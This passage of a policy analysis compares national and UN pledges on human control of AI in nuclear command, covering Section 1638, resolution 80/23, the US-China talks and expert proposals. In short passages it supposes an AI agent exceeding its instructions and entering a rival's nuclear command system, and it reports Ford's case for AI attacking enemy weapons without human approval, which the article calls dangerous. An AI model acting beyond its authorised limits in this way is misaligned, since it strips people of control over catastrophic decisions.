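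The direct version would comply with the Biden-Xi statement, because the president still decides. It would also comply with the Indian statement, and with Section 1638's principle as long as people carried out the order. The 2022 joint paper and the Nuclear Posture Review would rule it out, because telling a president that an attack is under way is among the actions most critical to informing him. A government that wanted the direct version could argue that the classification was not critical because the president would also hear from officers by telephone. It could also argue, under the 2026 American wording, that those officers were the human in the loop.

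The automatic version shows why it matters to cover execution. It would conflict with Section 1638 even if the president had approved every response beforehand, because not pressing a stop button is hardly a "positive human action". It would also conflict with the American promises of a human in the loop, because a person who can only stop the program is on the loop. A defender of the Biden-Xi statement's narrow wording might still say that a human controlled the decision, because the president chose to switch the program on and could stop it. Lowther and McGiffin make a similar point about their dead hand, for which the president would choose every response in advance.

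The Chinese and Russian texts are harder to apply. China promises human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but a program that classifies launches may not count as a weapons system. Russia promises that human judgement will be decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons", a phrase that could cover warning software or only the launch order. Perimeter would probably meet the Russian standard, since the leadership has to switch it on and a duty crew has to fire the command rockets.

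### What Congress has passed

Section 1638 is the only text in the table that a legislature made law, but its wording is weak. It declares it "the policy of the United States" that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action, but does not specify how the Pentagon should test a program or who should decide whether the program compromises that principle. Members of Congress could still cite the section if an administration proposed automatic launch. It would be harder to use against software that drafts strike options, because people would still execute whichever option the president chose.

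In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills on military AI in general, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act and the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that they are meant to preserve human accountability and judgement and to protect human skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November. The nuclear pledges do not cover the protection of skills, which matters because an officer who has relied on software to assess warnings for years may be in the loop but unable to tell when the software is wrong.

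### Resolution 80/23

Most other countries want the nuclear-armed states to promise more. Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the subject in 2025, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It is not legally binding. In its main paragraphs the Assembly:

- demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated;
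- urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this, and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons";
- asks those states to inform relevant forums voluntarily about their measures, "without prejudice to national security";
- stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
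- puts the subject on its agenda for the 2026 session.

The demand is broader than any of the national pledges because it applies to the whole command system, not only to decisions. It would cover the direct version of the launch program. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", so a government could claim that engineers who reviewed the program's performance monthly were overseeing it.

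The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

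Russia gave its reasons in the Assembly's disarmament committee the day before the committee was due to vote. According to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature". He said that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the matter first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He also objected that countries had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

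The complaint about definitions is correct, but it applies equally to Russia's own promise a few months later that human judgement would play "a decisive role". Russia has also opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it. If countries may not use a term until they define it, and may not discuss definitions at the UN until the nuclear-armed states have talked among themselves, those states can delay the matter indefinitely.

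The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. The objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as verification. But it does not fully explain voting against the resolution, because Australia also wanted more about the opportunities and still voted in favour to send a signal about human control.

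The three Western states had already promised human control over informing and executing decisions, so they probably did not object to the principle. But the resolution would also have asked them to show how they apply it. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. Pakistan objected instead that the resolution left out risks from AI beyond nuclear command systems and ignored differences in how countries run these systems and how much they disclose.

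The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation feared the resolution was a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". France and Britain did not oppose it, so their objection seems to have been specific to the nuclear text.

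### The conferences of 2026

The 2026 NPT Review Conference could have turned the separate promises into a common one, but it ended in May without a consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). That leaves only what the nuclear-armed states said about AI in the national reports they submitted. France's report recalled the 2022 joint paper, while the United States and Russia used new wording. These reports are a useful public record, but each government can replace its own without consulting anyone.

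Later in the year, members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons held their first review conference. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu, says that 75 member states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. None of the states asking for this stricter promise had nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

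### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than either has at the UN. Their 2024 statement was brief, but it followed months of US pressure on a reluctant China to discuss nuclear arms. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the two governments had held their first formal talks on AI that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly, a China specialist at the Wilson Center, called the statement the first kind of nuclear agreement the United States had reached with China.

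Trump and Xi discussed AI again at the White House in September 2026, and their governments published different accounts (compared in War on the Rocks, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the countries could continue their dialogue and "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese wording on human control applies to all AI, so it is broader than the 2024 statement, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or specify what control requires.

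*Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to an 11 November report whose headline announces the launch of the dialogue. If the headline is right, the two governments met their deadline. On 19 November, when Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, the two governments still had to work out how the incident channel would operate, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

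The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a further understanding that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". No written statement after the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm that Xi accepted his wording.

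Even if Xi did accept it, the understanding would do little about nuclear warning. It would cover conventional operations, which the 2024 statement did not, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and neither president has said which actions are "major". Bessent's other wording was that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The direct version of the launch program would meet that condition, because the president would still give the order.

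Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. A promise about who makes the final decision would not prevent such an error.

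### What the Brookings-Tsinghua experts propose

More specific proposals have come from a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Two participants published recommendations shortly before the September summit. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises the recommendations, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

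Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants to ban AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons.

Sisson's rule would fill a gap in the existing pledges, which mostly concern a country's control over its own nuclear weapons. A government could keep every promise in the table and still let an AI agent search a rival's military networks for weaknesses. If the agent exceeded its instructions and entered a nuclear command system, the rival might have minutes to judge whether this was the start of an attack. The rule would make clear that a government should not give an agent that authority, though it would not prevent a malfunction.

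Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise both could use the term while allowing their machines different amounts of autonomy. In February 2026, Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, called the 2024 statement an important point of agreement, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

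Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, which one side could use to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. There is some precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings.

The record with China is less encouraging. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. To be of much use in an AI incident that lasted minutes, a hotline would need officers on both sides with permission to answer at once, and perhaps to admit that they did not yet know what had happened.

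### Why the wording stays vague

Governments have several reasons to avoid detail, some better than others. Secrecy is a legitimate one, since a detailed account of how officers process a warning would also help an enemy. Pakistan's point that command systems differ is also reasonable, since a rule written for the American chain of command might make no sense for a much smaller arsenal.

Some officials also want to keep the option of using AI to advise leaders. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, argues in an essay for New Paradigms Forum that the 2024 statement dealt only with "low-hanging fruit", because leaders were already unlikely to hand the launch decision to a machine. He thinks decision support is more likely and could be valuable. Software might let a president under attack change a prepared plan, for example to spare a particular target, and learn the likely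 civilian toll before deciding. Ford accepts that overwhelmed operators may in practice defer to a computer, but says decision support should be compared with what a president could do today.

Ford even sees "some logic" in letting AI find and attack the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons without human approval once an all-out nuclear war has begun, to reduce the number that could be fired. He acknowledges that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement. It would also break the American promise to keep a human in the loop for executing the president's decisions. The proposal is dangerous because a false alarm could be mistaken for the start of such a war, whether by the program or its commanders.

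Competition is another reason for leaving a promise of human involvement undefined. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Bessent argued that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, fear of losing the AI race is a poor reason not to define the promise. A definition would have a greater downside if it also covered the software that informs decisions, because that is where officials expect AI to save time.

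The Arms Control Association says that countries have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. The new American-Chinese dialogue could change this, but neither government listed nuclear command on the dialogue's agenda in its September account.

Governments can disclose some details of their safeguards while keeping others secret. The United States already discloses that it looks for agreement between satellites and radars, and that two people must confirm a launch order. It could also state that an officer who has seen the satellite and radar data separately must confirm any warning of an attack before it reaches the president. An enemy would learn little about the sensors from this. The direct version of the launch program would clearly break such a rule, and so would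 a reviewed version in which the officer saw only the program's conclusion. The officer's check would take back some of the time the software saved.
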